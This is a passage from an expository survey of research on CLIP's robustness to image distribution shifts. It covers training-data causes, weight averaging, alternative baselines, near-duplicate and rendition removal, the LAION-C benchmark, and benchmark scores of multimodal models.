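The difference on ImageNetV2 is the smallest but perhaps the most surprising. The line Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier models predicts 64.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76.2% on ImageNet. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on that line, and CLIP is nearly six points above it. Among the accurate models Taori and colleagues had tested, the best was 2.1 points above the trend.

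The difference on ImageNet-A is the largest and the least informative, because ResNet-101 closely resembles the network whose errors were used to select the test images. The Noisy Student network had already reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A, although its ImageNet accuracy was 12 points higher than CLIP's. The ObjectNet figure slightly favors CLIP, which used ObjectNet's own class names. With ImageNet's names, CLIP scored 70.0%.

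Earlier remedies had given either a large gain on one natural shift or small gains on several. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes zero-shot CLIP as the first model to show consistently large gains across natural shifts. CLIP's results made it implausible that the trend among ImageNet models was a limit for image classifiers in general.

OpenAI suggested that a network trained on ImageNet can "cheat" on the benchmark by exploiting patterns that hold only in ImageNet, which a zero-shot model has had no chance to learn. But Radford and colleagues warned that their comparison did not prove this, because CLIP's large and varied dataset or its use of language could also explain the result.

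### Five possible causes

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the captions used as prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

They ruled out the number of images because training on random subsets had left effective robustness (ρ) unchanged in earlier experiments, but those experiments used ImageNet or smaller datasets. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, provides better evidence for web data. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites the OpenCLIP developers' observation that models trained on 15 million image-text pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million.

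Testing the captions was harder because it required pictures with both class labels and natural text. Fang and colleagues built such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions. A 2011 release of ImageNet listed the web address of every picture, and many addresses pointed to Flickr, which still had the photographer's title, description and tags. The team matched these pictures to the standard training set and removed offensive text, which left 463,622 pictures. For example, one photograph from the class "payphone" has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The text contains the class name in 94% of cases.

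Fang and colleagues then trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder once with captions and CLIP's contrastive loss, and once with ordinary class labels. The caption-trained network was much less accurate on ImageNet (31.5% against 48.7%). For a fair comparison, they also trained networks with class labels on only some of the images, which lowered the networks' accuracy to a similar level.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
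|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all pictures | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the pictures | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, 60% of the pictures | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

At similar ImageNet accuracy, captions gave no advantage on three of the four shifts and an advantage of about two points on ObjectNet. To test whether half a million captions were too few, the researchers took the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions, kept it fixed, and trained only a new image encoder (fourth row). Accuracy rose but followed the same trend.

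The second experiment removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. CLIP does show effective robustness when trained on this dataset. Fang and colleagues started from a network trained on the pictures without their text, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the text for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on them as an ordinary classifier.

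This classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although the classifier never used a language model. The network in the last row of the table above was more accurate on ImageNet, at 41.2%, but averaged 17.0% on the four shifts. Training on YFCC's images instead of ImageNet's therefore visibly improved effective robustness, even at these low accuracies, but using captions instead of labels made almost no difference.

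Prompts and the contrastive loss were easier to rule out as causes of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests of one CLIP model with differently worded prompts, including some that surrounded class names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses does. Models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet pictures without text had little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which is not contrastive, had somewhat more, for unknown reasons, but still far less than CLIP.

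Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness, and that language helps only indirectly, by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. Their experiments support the claim about the training distribution well for public datasets, but cannot test it directly on OpenAI's training set, which the company has not released. CLIP's poor performance on MNIST is consistent with the claim. Zero-shot CLIP classifies only 88% of the handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI attributes this to poor generalisation to images that CLIP's pretraining data does not cover.

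### Mixing web sources

Fang and colleagues call the better training distribution "more diverse", but they changed the training images without measuring their diversity. If diversity itself were the cause, combining several web sources should help. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, drawing on six web sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each.

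| Source | Origin of the pictures | Where it did well |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | |
| LAION | Web pages in the Common Crawl archive | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums | ObjectNet (best) |
| Shutterstock | A stock photo agency | ImageNet-Sketch (best), ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | |

All six sources followed the same line on ImageNetV2 but differed widely on the other distribution shifts. No source was best on all of those shifts, and carefully curated sources did not always do better.

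Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The trend line of these models lay between the lines for the two sources. As the researchers changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pictures gave almost the same line as the 15-million mixture, so doubling the data did not offset the loss of robustness from mixing. With other combinations of sources, too, a mixture was less robust to any given shift than its best single source.

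A simplified mathematical model explains why the amount of data and its source have different effects. Suppose that there are two classes, and that in each dataset they differ along some direction. A linear classifier learns the direction of its training data, with some error. Let $c_k$ be the cosine of the angle between the training direction and the direction of test set $k$, and let $r_k$ measure how clearly the classes differ in that test set. A further number $t$ grows with the amount of training data and shrinks with the randomness of the training method. With many dimensions and many examples,

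$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_k)=t\,c_k\,r_k.$$

Dividing the equation for the shifted test by the one for the standard test removes $t$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{c_{\text{shifted}}\,r_{\text{shifted}}}{c_{\text{standard}}\,r_{\text{standard}}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}).$$

Training on more data raises $t$ and moves a model along its line, while training on different data changes the cosines and therefore the line itself. Suppose $r$ is the same for both tests and the cosines are 0.8 for the standard test and 0.4 for the shifted one. The slope is then 0.5, and a model with 84% standard accuracy gets about 69% on the shifted test. If other training data raises the second cosine to 0.6, the slope becomes 0.75, and a model with the same standard accuracy gets about 77%. Mixing two datasets averages their directions, which gives a slope between the two.

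RedCaps is best on ObjectNet and Shutterstock is best on sketches, so someone who expects both kinds of picture may still prefer the compromise of mixing them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately on several shifts, then drawing more pictures from the better ones instead of sampling from all of them at random.

In the same mathematical model, filtering can also improve robustness if a classifier is trained on the examples that a more robust classifier favours. LAION's makers did something similar when they discarded all pairs whose picture and text OpenAI's CLIP rated as too dissimilar. The theorem may explain why models trained on LAION match OpenAI's, but Nguyen and colleagues did not show that training on the unfiltered data would have produced less robust models.

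### Model size

CLIP models of different sizes and architectures lie on about the same trend line, so size explains how accurate they are but not why they are above the ImageNet models. A rough check compares published scores with predictions from Recht and colleagues' line for earlier models. The scores are for the best CLIP model and two weaker ones that *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) uses as baselines.

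| Zero-shot CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Predicted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 63.4 | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |
| Middle | 68.3 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 6.3 |
| Best | 76.2 | 70.1 | 64.4 | 5.7 |

ImageNet accuracy rises by almost 13 points from the weakest model to the best, while the advantage over the trend stays at about six points. Average accuracy over the five shifts in the comparison with ResNet-101 still rises substantially, from 48.7% to 73.3%.

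Larger models provide limited evidence about the effect of size, because their developers usually changed the training data as well. BASIC, a later model of the same kind as CLIP, was trained on 6.6 billion images. Wortsman and colleagues also studied a vision transformer of the largest size in the original vision transformer paper, but it was trained on Google's collection of labelled images. The finding that size leaves ρ unchanged therefore rests mainly on models trained on the same data.

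### What fine-tuning on ImageNet does

Radford and colleagues also trained CLIP on ImageNet's labelled pictures, fitting a new final layer and leaving the image encoder unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 and fell on the other four shifts, by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

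The encoder's features had not changed, so the loss came from how the new layer weighted them. Fitting the layer to ImageNet gives weight to any feature that predicts the labels there, including features that are useless or misleading in a drawing. This fits OpenAI's account of cheating, but the gain on ImageNetV2 shows that the layer had specialised in pictures collected the way ImageNet's were, not just in the quirks of one test set. Radford and colleagues said they could not confidently determine how much of the gain came from misleading patterns.

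When CLIP was given a new final layer trained on 16 labelled images per class, it matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust. It was still more robust than ordinary models, but this advantage gradually shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

Fine-tuning the whole network does more damage. Wortsman and colleagues found that it lowered CLIP's average accuracy on the five shifts by almost five points, and that the loss depended heavily on the training settings. Changing the learning rate could alter accuracy under shift by as much as 8 points while ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, so a developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy would miss the difference.

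Their remedy, WiSE-FT, is to average the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The table uses $\alpha=0.5$, which they recommend when nothing is known about the pictures to come.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
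|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| New final layer | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

The averaged network does better than both networks it was made from on every test in the table, including ImageNet. It is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either of them.

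Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally gives a network no better than chance. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and apparently stays close enough to them that every mixture of the two remains accurate. Why this happens is still an open question.

When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, the benefit is easier to explain because averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted pictures, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet pictures. Suppose that for an embroidered goldfish the fine-tuned model gives "orange" 3.1 and "goldfish" 3.0, while the zero-shot model gives "orange" 3.0 and "goldfish" 5.0. The averages are 3.05 for "orange" and 4.0 for "goldfish", so the averaged model gives the more confident model's answer,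 which is correct.

WiSE-FT also improved accuracy on six other shifts, including gains of 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs and up to 23.2 on video. It lost at most 0.3 points on data like that used for fine-tuning. With BASIC, it raised average accuracy on the ImageNet shifts by more than seven points over ordinary fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, averaging the weights of early and late versions from one fine-tuning run to combine the variety of the early version's answers with the accuracy of the late version's.

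### Is ImageNet the right baseline?

All of these values of ρ use ImageNet accuracy to measure how well a model does on pictures like those it was trained on. That is correct for a model trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet differs somewhat from CLIP's training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this difference can determine the result.

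They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. Relative to their ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models appeared more robust. They then made a second standard test from YFCC pictures, labelled automatically by finding class names in the captions. Relative to accuracy on this test, the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust. Each group tended to look better when the standard test came from the other group's data, because a model scores lower on a test that doesn't match its training. That lower score reduces the accuracy predicted for it on ImageNetV2, so its actual accuracy there looks better by comparison.

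Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both standard accuracies, $x$ on the first test and $y$ on the second:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b.$$

The trend is now a plane instead of a line, and ρ is the distance above it in percentage points. The fit also includes models trained on mixtures of the two datasets.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let both weights be 0.5 and $b=-0.5$. Model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% on web pictures. Model B, trained on web pictures, scores 60% on ImageNet and 80% on web pictures. The plane predicts that each will score about 60% under the shift, and if they do, both have a ρ of zero. Suppose also that every model trained on ImageNet has the same gap between its two accuracies as A, measured on the logit scale. Such a model with B's 60% on ImageNet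 would score only about 36% under the shift. B would therefore look 24 points more robust than expected if the comparison used only ImageNet accuracy.

The table gives the average ρ of CLIP models that Shi and colleagues trained on 15 million pictures from YFCC or LAION.

| Shifted test | YFCC, ImageNet baseline | YFCC, both baselines | LAION, ImageNet baseline | LAION, both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
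| ImageNetV2 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.4 | 1.1 | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.6 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

(The values for the ImageNet baseline are lower than they would be in Taori and colleagues' method, because the line here was fitted to the web-trained models as well.)

Adding a second predictor always improves a fit somewhat, but the improvement here is too large to be trivial. On ImageNet-R, the share of variance explained in the comparison with LAION rose from 0.22 to 0.98. The plane also fit models that were not used to construct it. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, the average ρ fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. Networks made with WiSE-FT from LAION-trained models still had an average ρ of 4.7 points. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion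 from this, because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of an averaged network.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. This differs from Fang and colleagues' conclusion mainly in wording. Both groups find that the training pictures account for the difference between CLIP and ImageNet models, but Fang and colleagues call that difference robustness, while Shi and colleagues call it familiarity with other pictures. The 2023 result weakens the claim that web pretraining makes a network better at handling unfamiliar pictures in general. It doesn't change the raw scores, and someone classifying cartoons still has good reason to prefer CLIP, which scores 88.9% on renditions, to ResNet-101, which scores 37.7%.

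Nguyen and colleagues had already defended the older baseline on different grounds. They treat ρ as a measure of consistency between two related tests, whether or not either resembles the training data. People are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so an ideal classifier should be too. By that standard, CLIP is closer to the ideal.

The second baseline may also subtract too much. Shi and colleagues assume that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION resemble one another more than they resemble sketches. But if LAION's test pictures include many drawings, accuracy on them partly measures the ability to recognise drawings, and subtracting it hides the skill that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test. The results are compatible with this, since the second baseline made the largest difference on those two sets. Shi and colleagues also note that such tests may no longer be out-of-distribution for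 web-trained models. Their method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so outsiders, who lack OpenAI's dataset, cannot apply it to the CLIP models of 2021.

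## Whether the old benchmarks still test unfamiliar images, 2023 to 2026

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A show how a classifier handles unfamiliar pictures only if its training data did not include similar ones. This was mostly true of networks trained on ImageNet alone, because ImageNet consists largely of clear photographs. But the web is full of blurred snapshots, heavily compressed files, paintings and pictures of plush toys, so a high score from a model trained on web images may only show that its training data included similar pictures.

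In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near-duplicates of test pictures in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, 3.1% had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart there, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This correlation doesn't show that the duplicates caused the higher accuracy, because common objects in standard poses are easier to recognise and also more likely to have a close match on the web.

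### Removing the closest matches

To test the cause directly, the team deleted the close matches and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity $s$ of two pictures by comparing the features that an existing CLIP model computes for them. The aim was to make LAION no more similar to a test set than ImageNet is. For every test picture $t$, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set $D$ and deleted each LAION picture $x$ that was closer still:

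$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in D}s(t,z).$$

The team started from a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million pictures, and removed those that were more similar to a test picture than any ImageNet training picture was. For instance, if the closest ImageNet picture to a test sketch of a lighthouse had a similarity of 0.6, a LAION sketch at 0.8 was removed and one at 0.55 stayed. The team also added ImageNet's training pictures so that the closest remaining match would be the same in both datasets.

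| Matches removed | Pictures removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 72.90 | 50.21 | 23.33 |
| To ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 69.48 | 46.92 | 23.44 |
| To ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 69.35 | 44.78 | 22.70 |
| To ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 68.85 | 72.44 | 50.25 | 22.99 |
| To all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 67.88 | 44.12 | 22.15 |

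(The other three test sets were ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.)

Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that benchmark by 5.4 points. The retrained CLIP still scored 44.78%, while the trend among ImageNet models predicts about 14% for a network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Close matches therefore explain only about 15% of CLIP's original lead over that prediction. ImageNet-A had few close matches to remove, and CLIP's score on it barely changed. The team concluded that other properties of the web data must drive CLIP's performance.

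### Training on photographs alone

Deleting the sketches most similar to a sketch of a lighthouse still leaves millions of sketches of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, removed the whole category. One author sorted 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as photographs, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Collages, and tattoos on a clearly visible arm, counted as ambiguous.

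Two classifiers trained on these labels then sorted the whole collection. The team made them strict enough that about 98% of the pictures they accepted in a check were correctly classified. This yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, and left nearly two thirds of the collection unused. By the same standard, at least 7.9% of LAION consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

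The team then trained small CLIP models on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table shows their average accuracy across five photographic test sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and across seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training pictures | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88 | 21.98 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62 | 40.66 |
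| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP was nearly as good on photographs but lost almost half its accuracy on renditions. CLIP did as well when trained on the mixture (last row) as on the random sample, although the mixture lacks the random sample's many ambiguous pictures. The absence of those pictures from the photographs-only set therefore does not explain the drop.

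The 21.98% figure is slightly inflated because the rendition tests contain some photographs. When the team checked 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, they found 22 photographs and 119 ambiguous pictures. On cleaned test sets, the photographs-only model averaged 17.81% and the random-sample model 39.58%. The relative gap was about the same for every training set of 4 million pictures or more, so the team expects it to persist in larger models.

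The measurements from 2023 and 2024 are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier conclusion. The 2023 experiment showed that CLIP can recognise a sketched lighthouse without having trained on very similar sketches, and the 2024 experiment showed that it mostly cannot if it has trained on no renditions at all. When the team ran its new classifiers on the pruned dataset from 2023, it found that at least 6.4% of the pictures, or 11 million, were still renditions. A model could learn from drawings of cats how drawings work in general, and combine this with photographs of dogs to recognise a drawn dog. The team had raised that possibility in 2023 but could not test it then.

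The second experiment is more relevant to ImageNet-R's original purpose, which was to test networks trained only on photographs. Photographs alone help somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given score.

The results for photographic tests are more favourable to web data. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, CLIP trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on unfiltered LAION, well above the trend for ImageNet models. Removing the closest matches to these test sets from the training data had also made hardly any difference. Familiarity with renditions therefore can't explain CLIP's lead on these tests, and familiarity with near-copies of the test pictures probably doesn't either. Web photographs may still resemble the test sets in some broader way, such as showing more clutter.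 Pictures like those in ImageNet-A are hard to remove from a dataset because, unlike drawings, they don't form a recognisable category.

### LAION-C

The equivalent experiment for ImageNet-C would be to train on web images without any blur, noise or compression damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), including Robert Geirhos, who had led the work on texture bias, changed the test instead in *LAION-C*. They applied six highly artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 images. To make the task manageable for people, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

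The table gives the accuracy of the best person on each distortion, the best of the 58 models overall, and an ordinary ResNet-50. The best model is EVA, a very large vision transformer that was first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Best person (%) | EVA (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 58.0 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
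| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 55.3 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips sideways and separates the colours | 78.7 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 97.2 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Adds up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | Adds up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
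| Average | | 55.2 | 67.5 | 19.9 |

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. This shows that ImageNet-C's distortions are familiar to these models, but it doesn't show that LAION-C's are unfamiliar.

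They also measured a feature distance, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A CLIP-trained network turns every picture in two collections into a list of features. If the features have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is the best of the three arguments, because it doesn't depend on how well any classifier does. But the measure compares whole collections, so LAION could contain thousands of photo mosaics without visibly changing averages over hundreds of millions of pictures, and a few thousand examples may be enough for a model to learn from. Stronger distortions also tend to move the features further, whether or not a model was trained on them.

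The third argument is that models do much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Li and colleagues reason that a harder test is probably further from the training data. But low accuracy can't count as evidence of unfamiliarity here, because it was partly a design goal. They chose the distortions after finding that current models coped well with simpler ones, and they set the strengths so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would fall to chance at the top level.

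Difficulty also has other causes. At full strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, which would make the picture hard for any classifier, even one trained on many such pictures. The luminance checkerboard is as artificial as the other distortions, yet three of the models correctly classify more than 90% of the pictures altered this way. The training procedure can also introduce a distortion that is missing from the training pictures. EVA learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, so covered objects are hardly new to it, and Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain its good results on them.

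Li and colleagues ran a further experiment to check that LAION-C is solvable, and it gives better evidence. They took a vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION pictures and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on Glitched. (The paper gives conflicting starting figures for shapes and stickers.) Most of the original errors on these three distortions therefore came from a lack of training on them, since enough of the picture survived for the fine-tuned model to classify it. The same check on ImageNet-C would allow a fairer comparison of the two benchmarks than their raw difficulty does.

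ImageNet-C is still useful for comparing models. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on it, the ImageNet-C and LAION-C rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means the two benchmarks put about 83% of all pairs of models in the same order. The main difference is that the models' scores are more spread out on LAION-C.

### Comparison with people

Nineteen people took Li and colleagues' test in a darkened laboratory. Each saw 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and participants then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for good performance. Each person worked with only two of the six distortions, so the average of 55.2% for the "best person" combines the results of at least three people. The average person scored 47.0%.

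EVA beats the best people by wide margins on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, but trails them by two to nine points on the other three distortions. A second model, EVA-02, is about level with the best person on Glitched and slightly ahead on Vertical Lines. In 2018, people were far better than the best models on distorted pictures. The general multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer in text, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

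The models reach these scores in a different way from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency. If $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose two observers are each right on 60% of the pictures. By chance they would agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is $0.18/0.48$, or about 0.38. Between models and people, κ ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, much as in earlier work with older models. Models have become much more accurate since then, but their errors have not become more like people's. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise some heavily covered objects from the background visible between the stickers. If so, part of the models' lead comes from associating objects with their usual surroundings,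 the same association that misled networks on ImageNet-A.

Texture bias has also persisted as training data has grown. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) repeated Geirhos and colleagues' test of shape against texture on many models. Humans chose by shape 90% to 97% of the time, and none of the standard networks or large multimodal models matched that range.

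Lu and colleagues came much closer by changing the order of training. Newborns' sight is blurred, with little contrast or colour, and improves over years. They made a ResNet-50's training pictures improve in the same way, with the full training run corresponding to growth from birth to age 25. The table shows two versions trained on 1.5 million everyday pictures, one favouring accuracy and the other shape.

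| Training of ResNet-50 | Choices by shape | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 62.99 |
| Developmental, favouring accuracy | 70% | 65.03 |
| Developmental, favouring shape | 90% | |

The gradual rise in contrast mattered most. In a compromise version, it alone produced 73% shape choices, compared with 41% for gradual sharpening alone and 85% for all three changes together. Presenting the same mix of picture qualities in random order worked less well. Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to image corruptions. But the blurred, low-contrast training pictures overlap with ImageNet-C's blur and contrast corruptions, so Mintun and colleagues' objection that augmentation helps most against changes it resembles applies here too.

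### Where scores stand on the old benchmarks

The best scores on ImageNet-R leave little room for improvement. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) lists 95.46% accuracy for a large weight-averaged vision transformer. OpenCLIP's large "H" model reached 93.76% without fine-tuning on ImageNet.

Scores on ImageNet-C are further from their limit. The same OpenCLIP model classified 84.37% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly but only 66.96% of corrupted ones. Even if web training has made models familiar with blur and noise, such corruptions still lower their accuracy. Some of the loss is unavoidable because the most severe corruptions nearly destroy the picture.

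Scores on ImageNet-A still vary widely. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 2023 paper compares two small CLIP models of the same design, one trained by OpenAI and the other on LAION-400M. Both have about 63% accuracy on ImageNet, but the OpenAI model scores 31.44% on ImageNet-A and the LAION model 21.64%. On ImageNet-Sketch the LAION model does better, with 49.39% against 42.32%. Two web datasets of similar size can therefore produce models with quite different strengths. The best CLIP model of 2021 had already reached 77.1% on ImageNet-A, so the test is still hard for small models but much less so for large ones.

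The EPFL team also tested general multimodal models, giving each one the list of possible classes and several pictures at a time. The last column is the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model keeps on ImageNet-C.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H | 84.37 | 66.96 | 93.76 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 77.20 | 62.46 | 84.38 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.78 | 55.67 | 82.05 | 74% |
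| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.88 | 56.14 | 71.42 | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.85 | 40.76 | 70.36 | 65% |
| o4-mini | 55.90 | 37.22 | 56.05 | 67% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.54 | 38.92 | 66.31 | 70% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. All of them keep a larger share of their accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50, which keeps about half. GPT-4o keeps as large a share as OpenCLIP, though its starting accuracy is lower. Most of the models score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but ImageNet-R has only 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so the higher scores don't show that renditions such as embroidery are easier to classify than photographs.

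Some results suggest that the scores depend on more than vision. The reasoning model o4-mini did better when given fewer pictures at once. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a point higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although ImageNetV2's pictures are slightly harder and OpenCLIP scored six points lower on them than on ImageNet.

### Label errors and answer formats

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the gap between multimodal models and ordinary classifiers comes from the test itself. Annotators relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 classes and could give each one several labels. About 38% showed objects of more than one class, and for about 14% the annotators did not accept the original label.

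| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.13 | 90.04 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.14 | 87.12 |
| DINOv3, with class names as text | 80.96 | 85.02 |
| GPT-4o | 76.40 | 82.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74 | 76.68 |

SigLIP 2, like CLIP, learned from captioned images, and DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images. EVA-02 was fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the new labels reduce its lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7.

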